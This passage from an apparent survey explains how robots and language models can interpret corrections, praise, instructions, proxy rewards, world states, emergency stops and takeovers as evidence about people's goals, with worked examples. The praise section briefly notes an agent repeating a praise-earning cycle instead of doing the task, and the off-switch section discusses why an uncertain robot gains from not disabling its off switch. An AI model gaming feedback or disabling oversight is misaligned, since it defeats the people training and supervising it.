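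In their model, the person wants a high task reward but dislikes effort, and picks a force with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Computing Q-values for every candidate objective takes too long for a robot that has to react in the middle of a task. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore replace the force with the trajectory it implies. If ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory, the intended one is

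$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H,$$

where U_H contains the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, μ scales the change, and the matrix A determines how it spreads along the path. Jeon and colleagues write the same idea as an optimisation problem. If the person displaces the arm by Δq at time t, then ψ(Δq) is the trajectory closest to the plan among those that keep its start and end and pass through the displaced position at time t:

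$$\psi(\Delta q) = \arg\min_{\xi} \lVert \xi - \xi_R \rVert_A^2.$$

Suppose a path has five waypoints and someone moves the middle one sideways by 1. If A measures ordinary distance, the solution moves only that waypoint, so the displacements are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the new path has a spike. If A instead penalises differences between neighbouring displacements, the solution is 0, ½, 1, ½, 0. Bajcsy and colleagues used a norm based on acceleration, which also gives a smooth bend. They assumed that people who push the path intend this smoothness, and did not fit it to data.

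The choice set contains every displacement the person could have caused. For a faultless person, the observed push satisfies

$$r(\psi(\Delta q)) \ge r(\psi(\Delta q')) \quad \text{for every } \Delta q'.$$

One interpretation of a correction is that the person pushed the robot in exactly the right direction and by exactly the right amount. A weaker interpretation, which Jeon and colleagues call improvement, is that the person supplied a better trajectory. The choice set then contains only that trajectory and the robot's original, and the grounding is the identity, so the inequality is just r(ξ_improved) ≥ r(ξ_R), as in any comparison.

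Suppose the rug robot is about to take path A and the owner pushes it onto a path C, which clips one rug cell and costs 5 in movement, so that it returns 5 − p. A push twice as far would have put the robot on path B. With β at 0.5 and equal initial belief in the three penalties, the robot's beliefs after the push are:

| Rug penalty p | Improvement (C chosen over A) | Correction (C chosen over A and B) | Correction with a cost of effort |
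|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Each column makes a different penalty most likely. Read as an improvement, the push shows that the owner wants less rug, which favours the highest penalty. Read as a correction, it also shows that the owner could have pushed the robot right off the rug and didn't, which favours no penalty. The last column subtracts 1 for the effort of pushing to C and 4 for pushing to B. The owner may then have stopped short of B because pushing is tiring, so the middle penalty becomes the most likely. Bajcsy and colleagues include an effort term of this kind in their model, but Jeon and colleagues' formula for corrections leaves it out.

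The algorithm that runs on the robot is simpler than any of this. To avoid integrating over every trajectory the person might have intended, Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the likelihood around the robot's own plan:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\big(\theta \cdot (\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big).$$

Here Φ counts the features along a trajectory and θ holds their weights. The effort term doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out when the robot searches for the most probable weights. With a prior that keeps the weights near their starting values, the search reduces to

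$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

If the pushed trajectory runs closer to the table than the planned one, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The calculation no longer includes the pushes that the person could have made but didn't. In practice, the method is closer to improvement than to the 2020 model of corrections.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested it with ten people and a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm started with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or passed it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the robot's path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot's at 1.7, though they found the two about equally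 predictable. The experimenters chose the objectives and showed participants the desired path, and the robot had only two features to learn about. The study shows that a robot can recover a known objective from pushes, but not whether the smooth bend matches what people have in mind when the objective is their own.

Someone who pushes the arm towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and the update then changes the weight on the cup's angle too. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, deal with this by assuming that a person tries to change only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. The person can change a different feature a moment later, but if they deliberately lower and level the cup in one movement, the robot learns about only one of the two.

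### Praise and punishment

A trainer who presses "good" or "bad" refers only to the behaviour that just happened. The literal interpretation treats each press as reward for the agent to maximise. This often fails because the agent can find a cycle of actions that keeps earning praise and repeat it instead of doing the task.

TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009) avoids such cycles by not planning ahead. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes TAMER as treating each rating as a sample from an unknown reward function, fitting a model to the ratings and picking the action with the highest predicted rating. There is no choice set, because the rating is just a number for the model to reproduce. TAMER therefore needs people to rate an action in a given situation the same way every time, whatever the agent did before.

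MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner behaved earlier. They recruited participants online to train a virtual dog, which had to walk to a goal as fast as possible without stepping on certain cells. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were scripted so that in the first two runs it cut through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant. In the third run, every dog took the safe detour. The average rating for the identical first step of that run was +9.8 from people whose dog had cut through the forbidden cells, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking the best route.

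People may have been judging the dog against both its earlier runs and the fastest safe route, which they had been asked for. A fixed reward function can't explain their ratings, because it can't give the same step both a positive and a negative rating. Comparison with the dog's earlier runs alone doesn't fit the ratings either. A dog that repeats its detour is doing no better or worse than before, so its rating should be about zero, but people clearly punished it.

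MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action,

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where Q is the expected return from taking action a and then following the agent's current policy π, and V is the expected return from following π all along. The advantage is positive when the action beats what the agent usually does, and it shrinks to zero as the action becomes usual. This would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on, although fatigue would explain it too. Their algorithm, COACH, skips the reward function and uses each rating directly to make the action more or less likely.

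The two interpretations gave different results on a small wheeled robot. The trainer first taught TAMER to stay still in front of a ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large number, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. But after the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still. With COACH, any positive rating strengthens the action. It learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and chose training strategies that suit COACH. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later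 found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

Jeon and colleagues bring back the reward function but keep the idea of expectations. The person chooses from {+1, −1}, where +1 (praise) stands for the trajectory the robot took, ξ_R, and −1 (punishment) stands for the trajectory the person expected, ξ_expected. If the person never makes mistakes, praise means r(ξ_R) ≥ r(ξ_expected) and punishment means the reverse. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the two-option Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each label.

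How the robot should interpret praise depends on the trajectory the owner expected, which the robot may never have seen. Suppose the rug robot takes path A and the owner praises it. If the owner expected path B, the praise means that A is better than B, and at β = 0.5 the robot's belief in a penalty of 0 rises from one third to 0.85. If the owner expected the robot to wander over four rug cells in six moves, as it did yesterday, that belief instead falls from one third to 0.27. In that case, praise for walking on the rug is weak evidence that the owner dislikes the robot walking there, much as participants rewarded the bad dog for a detour that others punished.

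### A thumbs-up for a language model

Companies that run chatbots can collect approval and disapproval more easily than comparisons, because a user has to judge only one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a language model on such labels, based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

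Let π_θ be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before the training. The reward of an answer y to a prompt x is the log of how much more likely training has made it:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The value of the answer to the user is then

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x, y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down,} \end{cases}$$

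where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), the weights λ are 1 by default, and training maximises the average of v. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current model from the frozen one, which is the same thing as the average reward of the answers the current model would give. With the default weights, v is exactly the probability that the two-option Boltzmann rule gives to the label, if a thumbs-down stands for the current model's average answer. KTO has therefore replaced the unknown expected trajectory with something that a computer can estimate.

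Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate the reference point only roughly, because sampling fresh answers is slow. They pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, average the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased but point out that a user's own reference point is also biased, towards answers the user has recently rated.

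KTO also differs from the 2020 formalism in maximising the probability of the label instead of its logarithm. Suppose a user approves of an answer that the model considers terrible. The logarithm gives this label a large influence on training, whereas KTO's value function is almost flat there, so the label has hardly any effect. That protects the model from mislabelled answers, but it also means that the model can ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by training the same model on the same dataset and testing it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

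| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with the logarithm | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| DPO, a standard method for preference pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |

Removing the reference point lowers the score by about four points, and taking the logarithm lowers it by about ten. On this test, the objective closest to the 2020 likelihood did much worse than KTO's. But the scores measure problem-solving, so they don't show whether users compare an answer with the model's average. The researchers also made the labels from preference pairs instead of collecting real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They counted each preferred answer as approved and each rejected one as disapproved, which they call a naive assumption.

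In principle, approval can carry information that comparisons lack. A thumbs-down for each of two answers shows that neither was good enough, which a comparison between them can't show. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change preferences between them, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it does change their values if the reference point stays fixed.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) draws on the KTO objective for image generation. It describes a reference point that averages over all prompts in the dataset, so answers to easy and hard prompts are compared with the same baseline. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO as part of a method for making reasoning models more factual.

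### Instructions

An instruction such as "avoid the rug" is compatible with many trajectories. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be Λ, all the instructions the person might have given in this setting. If G(λ) is the set of trajectories consistent with instruction λ, then ψ(λ) gives each of them the same probability. A faultless speaker's instruction λ* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \text{Unif}(G(\lambda^*))}[r(\xi)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \text{Unif}(G(\lambda))}[r(\xi)] \quad \text{for every } \lambda \in \Lambda.$$

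A robot that takes "avoid the rug" literally can comply by never moving. People know the speaker didn't mean this, because someone who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. Linguists call this inference pragmatic, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their model of instructions is equivalent to a standard account of it, the rational speech acts model. Their model needs no extra rule for the inference, because the denominator of its choice rule already includes the other things the speaker could have said.

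Take the robot that knows the rug penalty is 3 but not whether reaching the goal is worth 10 or 0. It can follow path A, follow path B or stand still, and the owner has three possible instructions:

| Instruction | Consistent trajectories | Average return if the goal is worth 10 | Average return if the goal is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | B, standing still | 2 | −3 |
| "Cross the room" | A, B | 2 | −8 |
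| "Stay there" | standing still | 0 | 0 |

Before the owner speaks, the goal's two possible values are equally likely and path B has an expected return of −1. A literal robot that hears "avoid the rug" only rules out path A, so it stands still. At β = 0.5, the owner says "avoid the rug" with probability 0.42 if the goal is valuable and 0.18 if it isn't. A robot that takes these probabilities into account raises its belief that the goal is valuable to 0.70. Path B's expected return then rises to about 1, so the robot walks round the rug.

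If the designer leaves "stay there" off the list, the robot's belief in a valuable goal falls to 0.35 and it stands still after all. So the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a clear sentence if the designer misjudges what else the owner might have said.

The uniform distribution is also questionable. In a real room, most trajectories that avoid the rug are aimless, and they dominate the average. Jeon and colleagues allow for other distributions, and in their gridworld they ground "avoid the rug" only to trajectories that run from the start to the goal without touching the rug. That is a sensible reading, but the designer has then told the robot that the owner wants it to reach the goal, information that isn't in the instruction.

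Some instructions, such as "stay further from the rug", are relative to what the robot has just done. The consistent set then depends on the trajectory the owner has watched, so the instruction is like a push with a direction but no definite length. A designer who treats it as an improvement need only assume that some change in that direction is better than none.

### Reward functions as evidence

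Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward function written by the designer needs interpretation, because designers test it in the situations they think of and the robot later encounters others. In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never considers lava, so the reward function has no sensible value for it, and the robot may drive straight into it.

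They call the written function a proxy reward and assume that a designer is likely to choose it to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In the 2020 formalism, the choice set contains all the proxy rewards the designer might have written, and ψ maps a proxy r̃ to π(ξ | r̃), the distribution over trajectories that the robot follows in the training environment when it optimises r̃. A faultless designer's proxy satisfies

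$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r)}[r(\xi)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r')}[r(\xi)] \quad \text{for every alternative proxy } \tilde r'.$$

Suppose the owner wrote the robot's reward function while testing it in a room without a rug, and left the rug out. A robot that reads the function literally sets the penalty to 0 and takes path A. But all three penalties lead to the same behaviour in that room, so the owner was equally likely to write this function whichever penalty is true. A robot that accounts for this keeps its beliefs at one third each, so the average penalty is 3 and path B is better by 4. It can do this only if it knows which room the owner had in mind.

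The denominator takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the actual proxy, then runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more competent the designer, the larger β is.

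They tested this in simulated grids of dirt and grass, with lava appearing only at test time. The cautious robot sampled reward functions from its beliefs and chose a path that did well even under the worst of them. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot saw only 50 raw sensor features. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target, and the cautious robot did worse because it had to fit a linear reward function to behaviour that depended on the classifier's non-linear output. No human designers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's proxies fit the assumption.

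Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Judging the "worst" case also requires a reference point, just as praise does. If we subtract one option's features from every option's, that option scores zero under every reward function, and a cautious robot will choose it unless some alternative is better under all of them. In the trials, the best reference was the average behaviour from training.

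### The state of the room

People leave evidence of what they want even when they aren't giving feedback. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, someone has probably been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer a reward function from a single observation of this kind, the state s₀ in which the robot starts work. They imagine that a person has been acting in the environment for T steps, and they add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀:

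$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\xi \mid r).$$

The probability of each possible past comes from the maximum causal entropy model of demonstrations. The method is therefore inverse reinforcement learning in which the robot observes only the last state of the demonstration.

Jeon and colleagues had to change this formula to fit it into their formalism. Their choice set is every state the robot might have found, and ψ maps a state to the uniform distribution over the pasts that end in it. The average return goes into the exponent:

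$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s_0)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{s} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

For a faultless person, the pasts that end in s₀ must have at least as high an average return as those that end in any other state. Jeon and colleagues call their version almost the same as the original, but the two can disagree badly. Suppose the robot finds a clean rug. Two pasts would have left it clean: path B, which returns 4, and an aimless walk of 16 moves that reaches the goal and returns −6. One past, path A, would have left it dirty. At β = 0.5, the probability of a clean rug is:

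| Rug penalty p | Adding up the pasts (2019) | Averaging the returns (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In both versions, a clean rug is evidence of a higher penalty. But if the penalty is 3, the 2020 version predicts that the rug will usually be dirty, even though path B is better than path A by 4. This is because the aimless walk lowers the average for a clean rug, and each additional pointless route would lower it further. Pointless routes hardly matter in the original because people rarely take them. The 2020 version in effect assumes that the person chose a final state and then took a random route to it, so the original is the better model of how people behave.

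Shah and colleagues tested the original in small gridworlds, combining the inferred reward with an incomplete one specified by the designer. The robot avoided a vase that the designer's reward did not mention. It learned to pick more apples from seeing a basket that held two. It also learned to put batteries in a toy train, even when the designer's reward left the train out. In that case, two standard methods for avoiding side effects did not do so, because they penalised using up a battery.

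The robot failed by breaking a vase that stood far from any route the person would have taken. The person would never have been near the vase, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that they cared about it. The robot did better when it didn't know where the person had started, because some of the possible starting points led past the vase.

The results also depend on T, the number of steps the robot assumes the person has been acting. If T is only a step or two, the robot learns very little. If T is far too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, but it can miss what to do, because two apples in 100 steps suggest the person doesn't care much for apples. The robot also needs to know how the world changes by itself, or it can't tell what the person caused. Shah and colleagues supplied this knowledge along with hand-written features, and they describe both as unrealistic assumptions.

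All five groundings need some model besides the reward function, and the last column of the table marks whether the designer has to assume it or can learn it from data:

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for | Model that the grounding needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical correction | Every displacement of the arm | The planned path with a smooth bend | Assumed: how a push spreads along the path |
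| Praise or punishment | +1 and −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person expected | Assumed or estimated: the person's expectation |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | All consistent trajectories, equally likely | Learned: which trajectories fit the words. Assumed: the alternative instructions |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might write | The robot's behaviour under it in training | Assumed: the training environment and how the robot plans in it |
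| State of the world | Every state the robot might find | All pasts that end in it, equally likely | Assumed: how the world changes, and how long the person has been acting |

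## Emergency stops: competing readings, 2017 to 2026

When someone presses a stop button, the robot learns only that the button was pressed and when. A push on its arm would at least indicate a direction. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several groundings for the stop signal. They disagree about which alternatives the person has in mind, and about whether the person is judging what the robot is about to do or what it has already done. Depending on the grounding, the robot could take the same stop as evidence that the owner hates the rug, as evidence that the owner doesn't mind it, or as no evidence about the rug.

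### Stop or carry on

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors introduced the off-switch game, which reduces the problem to a single decision. As Jeon and colleagues describe it, the robot takes its one possible action unless the person intervenes, in which case it does nothing. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, and the action has an unknown utility u. A faultless person never intervenes when u is above 0, so the robot can infer from an intervention that u is at most 0.

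An uncertain robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose its only action is to take path A, and it believes equally in rug penalties of 0, 3 and 6. The action is worth 6, 0 or −6, which averages 0. If a faultless owner decides whether to stop it, the robot keeps the 6 and avoids the −6, so the average rises to 2. An owner who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5 still raises it to about 1.8. The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot already knew that the penalty was 0, an owner who sometimes pressed the switch by mistake could only lower its return.

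Real stops usually come partway through a task. Jeon and colleagues extend the game by grounding "off" to a trajectory in which the robot follows its plan up to time t and then stays where it is until time runs out. Not pressing the button stands for the whole planned trajectory, ξ_R. If ξ_off is the stopped trajectory, the likelihood is

$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}}))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}})) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))},$$

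and for a faultless person it reduces to r(ξ_off) ≥ r(ξ_R).

Suppose the robot sets out on path A and the owner stops it after its first move, which takes it across bare floor to the edge of the rug. The stopped trajectory returns −1, and the full plan would have returned 6 − 2p. With β at 0.5, the owner stops the robot with probability 0.03 if the penalty p is 0, 0.38 if it is 3 and 0.92 if it is 6. If the robot initially considers these three penalties equally likely, its belief in a penalty of 6 rises to 0.69. The belief rises even though the robot hasn't touched the rug, because the owner gave up the reward for reaching the goal to prevent the rest of the path.

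The moves before the stop belong to both trajectories, so they cancel, and the model compares only the rest of the plan with standing still. This makes sense if the person is looking ahead. But if the owner presses the button after the robot has crossed both rug cells, only the move to the goal remains. That move is worth 9 whatever the penalty is, so the robot learns nothing about the rug from the stop. The model also treats the time of the stop as given, so it doesn't account for the owner waiting when they could have pressed the button earlier.

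A stop also means something different if the owner had other ways to intervene. Suppose the owner could have pushed the robot onto path B, which returns 4. If we model the owner as choosing between stopping, pushing and leaving the robot alone, the probability of a penalty of 6 after the stop is 0.46 instead of 0.69, because an owner who just wanted to protect the rug would normally have pushed. The stop now has a probability below 0.08 under every penalty, which suggests that the owner had some other reason to stop the robot.

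Jeon and colleagues model this situation in two stages and call the first one the meta-choice. The person first picks a kind of feedback, and then an option within it. If 𝒞ᵢ is the choice set for feedback of kind i, then

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(\mathcal{C}_i)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(\mathcal{C}_j)}[r(\xi)]\big)},$$

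where ψ₀(𝒞ᵢ) is the distribution of trajectories the person would bring about with that kind of feedback, and β₀ is how reliably they pick the best kind.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea that a person's choice between kinds of feedback is itself informative. They used a gridworld with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that also considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the robot could infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly. Jeon and colleagues suggest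 dropping that assumption for people who are poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

### Choosing when to stop

Ghosal and colleagues put the timing into the choice set. They assume that the person can see the robot's planned trajectory ξ and picks the point at which it should end. Each option is a stopping time, grounded to the part of the plan that the robot has completed by then:

$$P(t \mid \xi, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:t}))}{\sum_{k=0}^{T} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:k}))}.$$

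The last option is the full plan, so a run without a stop is a choice like any other.

On path A, the return so far is 0 before the robot moves, then −1, −2 − p and −3 − 2p, and finally 6 − 2p at the goal. With β at 0.5, the probability of a stop after the first move is 0.03 if the penalty is 0, 0.22 if it is 3 and 0.36 if it is 6. The belief that the penalty is 6 is then 0.59, lower than the 0.69 from the two-option model.

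This entire drop comes from the option to stop the robot before it moves. An owner who hates the rug would have done slightly better to stop the robot at once, because each move lowers the reward. But in Ghosal and colleagues' notation, even the shortest option contains one state and one action, so strictly speaking the owner can't stop the robot before its first move. Without the option to stop at once, the belief in a penalty of 6 is 0.70, almost the same as in the two-option model.

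The two models differ much more when the stop comes later. Suppose again that the owner stops the robot after both rug cells. In the stopping-time model, this means the owner preferred a path with two rug cells to shorter ones with one or none. That is evidence that the rug doesn't matter, so the robot's belief that the penalty is 0 rises to 0.69. If the owner wanted the robot to avoid the rug but was slow to find the button, the robot has learned the opposite preference.

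The models also differ in what happens after the stop. Jeon and colleagues' robot stays where it is until time runs out, so if it lost reward for every second on the rug, stopping there would keep reducing its total reward. Ghosal and colleagues end the episode at the stop, so the robot loses no reward by waiting. But their options then have different lengths, so adding a positive constant to every step's reward makes late stops more likely. Adding the constant doesn't have this effect in the two-option model.

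Ghosal and colleagues tested the model on simulated stops. Their study with seven people collected only demonstrations and comparisons, so it doesn't show whether anyone chooses when to stop as the model assumes.

### Reacting to mistakes

Baur and colleagues model a person who watches the robot and loses patience. They score each action by how much worse it is than the best one available:

$$\Delta_R(s, a) = \max_b Q_R^*(s, b) - Q_R^*(s, a).$$

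The mistakes add up, and the total determines the hazard, which is the probability of a stop at step τ if none has happened yet:

$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau - t}\, \Delta_R(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

A larger λ means a less forgiving person. The factor ρ, which is above 0 and at most 1, controls how quickly old mistakes fade. At ρ = 1 the person never forgets one. The first stop happens at step τ if the person has let all the earlier steps pass, so

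$$P(\tau_{\text{stop}} = \tau \mid R) = h(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau - 1} \big(1 - h(t)\big).$$

Take the robot on path A with a rug penalty of 3, and count each rug cell as a mistake of 3. (The exact figures depend on how easily the robot could leave the rug halfway. They would add up to 4, the amount by which path A falls short of path B.) With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Mistake | Total so far | Hazard | Probability that the stop comes here |
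|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (floor) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (rug) | 3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 (rug) | 3 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The remaining 0.05 is the probability that the owner never stops the robot. Baur and colleagues treat a run with no stop as right-censored, the survival-analysis term for an observation that ends before the event occurs. Such a run shows only that the person had not lost patience by its end. Its usual likelihood is the product of 1 − h(t) over all its steps, which here is 1 for a penalty of 0, 0.05 for 3 and 0.002 for 6. If the owner lets the robot complete path A, the probability of a penalty of 0 therefore rises from one third to 0.95. A run with no stop can be very informative, provided that the owner was watching.

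Under this model, nobody stops a robot that has made no mistake. The stop after the first move, which the other two models can explain easily, has a probability of zero under all three penalties, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero and give no posterior. The problem would be worse if the robot also considered a reward function under which the first move was already a mistake, for instance because the owner wanted it to stay put. The robot would then become certain of that reward function, even if the owner had only been protecting the rug.

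The table compares the three models for stops at different points on path A, again with β = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 1. The stopping-time model includes the option to stop before the first move, and the hazard model counts each rug cell as a mistake of size p.

| The owner stops the robot after | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6: two options (Jeon and colleagues) | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6: all stopping times (Ghosal and colleagues) | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6: hazard (Baur and colleagues) |
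|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1, on the floor | 0.02, 0.28, 0.69 | 0.04, 0.37, 0.59 | Undefined |
| Move 2, on the first rug cell | 0.05, 0.21, 0.74 | 0.29, 0.53, 0.19 | 0, 0.39, 0.61 |
| Move 3, on the second rug cell | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.28, 0.02 | 0, 0.58, 0.42 |

In the last row, the same press leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged, leads it to conclude that the rug is probably harmless, or rules out a harmless rug, depending on what the model assumes the owner knows. The two-option and stopping-time models assume that the owner foresees the robot's plan, while the hazard model assumes that the owner reacts to mistakes the robot has already made. Which model suits a given robot is an empirical question, but none of the three papers tests its stop model on real people. Baur and colleagues, for example, generated their stops from the hazard model itself.

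### What people do when they take over

The closest human evidence comes from interventions in which the person takes over the controls instead of stopping the robot. A takeover contains more information than a stop because the robot also observes what the person does next, but both raise the question of why the person intervened at that moment.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from anticipation. In their example, a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person would probably step in before it got there, and would be less likely to do so if the jar were plastic. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do and on how bad the outcome would be. In their model, the person compares their own action a with the action a′ that they expect from the robot:

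$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s, a) - Q(s, a')] - c\big)\Big].$$

Here π_h is the person's own policy, π̂ is their mental model of the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the net advantage into a probability. Suppose the robot is at the edge of the rug, the owner expects it to step onto the rug, and steering it aside would be better by 3. If c is 2, the owner intervenes with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, although the robot has done nothing wrong yet. Under the hazard model, the probability of this intervention would be zero.

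Because the formula gives a probability for every state, the steps at which the person leaves the robot alone also count as evidence. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, contrasts this with methods that treat every intervention as the same fixed penalty. Those methods lose the information in the intervention's timing, and a person may stop a robot because they expect an error rather than because one has occurred.

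MILE doesn't produce a reward function. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two actions:

$$Q(s, a) - Q(s, a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s).$$

Korkmaz and Bıyık substitute this into the intervention model and train two neural networks together, one for the policy the person wants and one for the person's expectations. They tested the method on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole in a box. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the policy succeeded 80% of the time. The other methods they tried improved little.

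Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task. Each participant first watched three of the robot's attempts to learn what to expect, and could then take over at any time. Participants did so in about 30–40% of cases, so a rule that always predicts no intervention would be right 60–70% of the time. The model predicted interventions better than this rule and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This supports the idea that expectations matter, but neither alternative represented a person who reacts to what the robot has just done. The model uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people also consider how things develop, for example by waiting for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

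Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, looked directly at when people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks, and took over when they wanted to. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, of which about 40,000 were interventions. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy with its own value functions to estimate how good every state and action was.

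Takeovers followed periods in which the robot had stopped making progress, or had lost ground, over the previous k steps. People did not seem to be reacting to single bad actions, since the value of the robot's action relative to the best one was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model. If the value of the robot's state has risen by less than a threshold δ over the last k steps, the person intervenes with one fixed probability, and otherwise with a lower one.

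The researchers checked the model by using it to simulate supervisors for six learning algorithms and ranking the algorithms by final success. The ranking matched the one from real supervisors exactly (rank correlation 1.0). Simulated supervisors who reacted to single bad actions, or who intervened at random at the true average rate, agreed less well with the real ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only six algorithms, and the researchers had tuned k and δ on human data.

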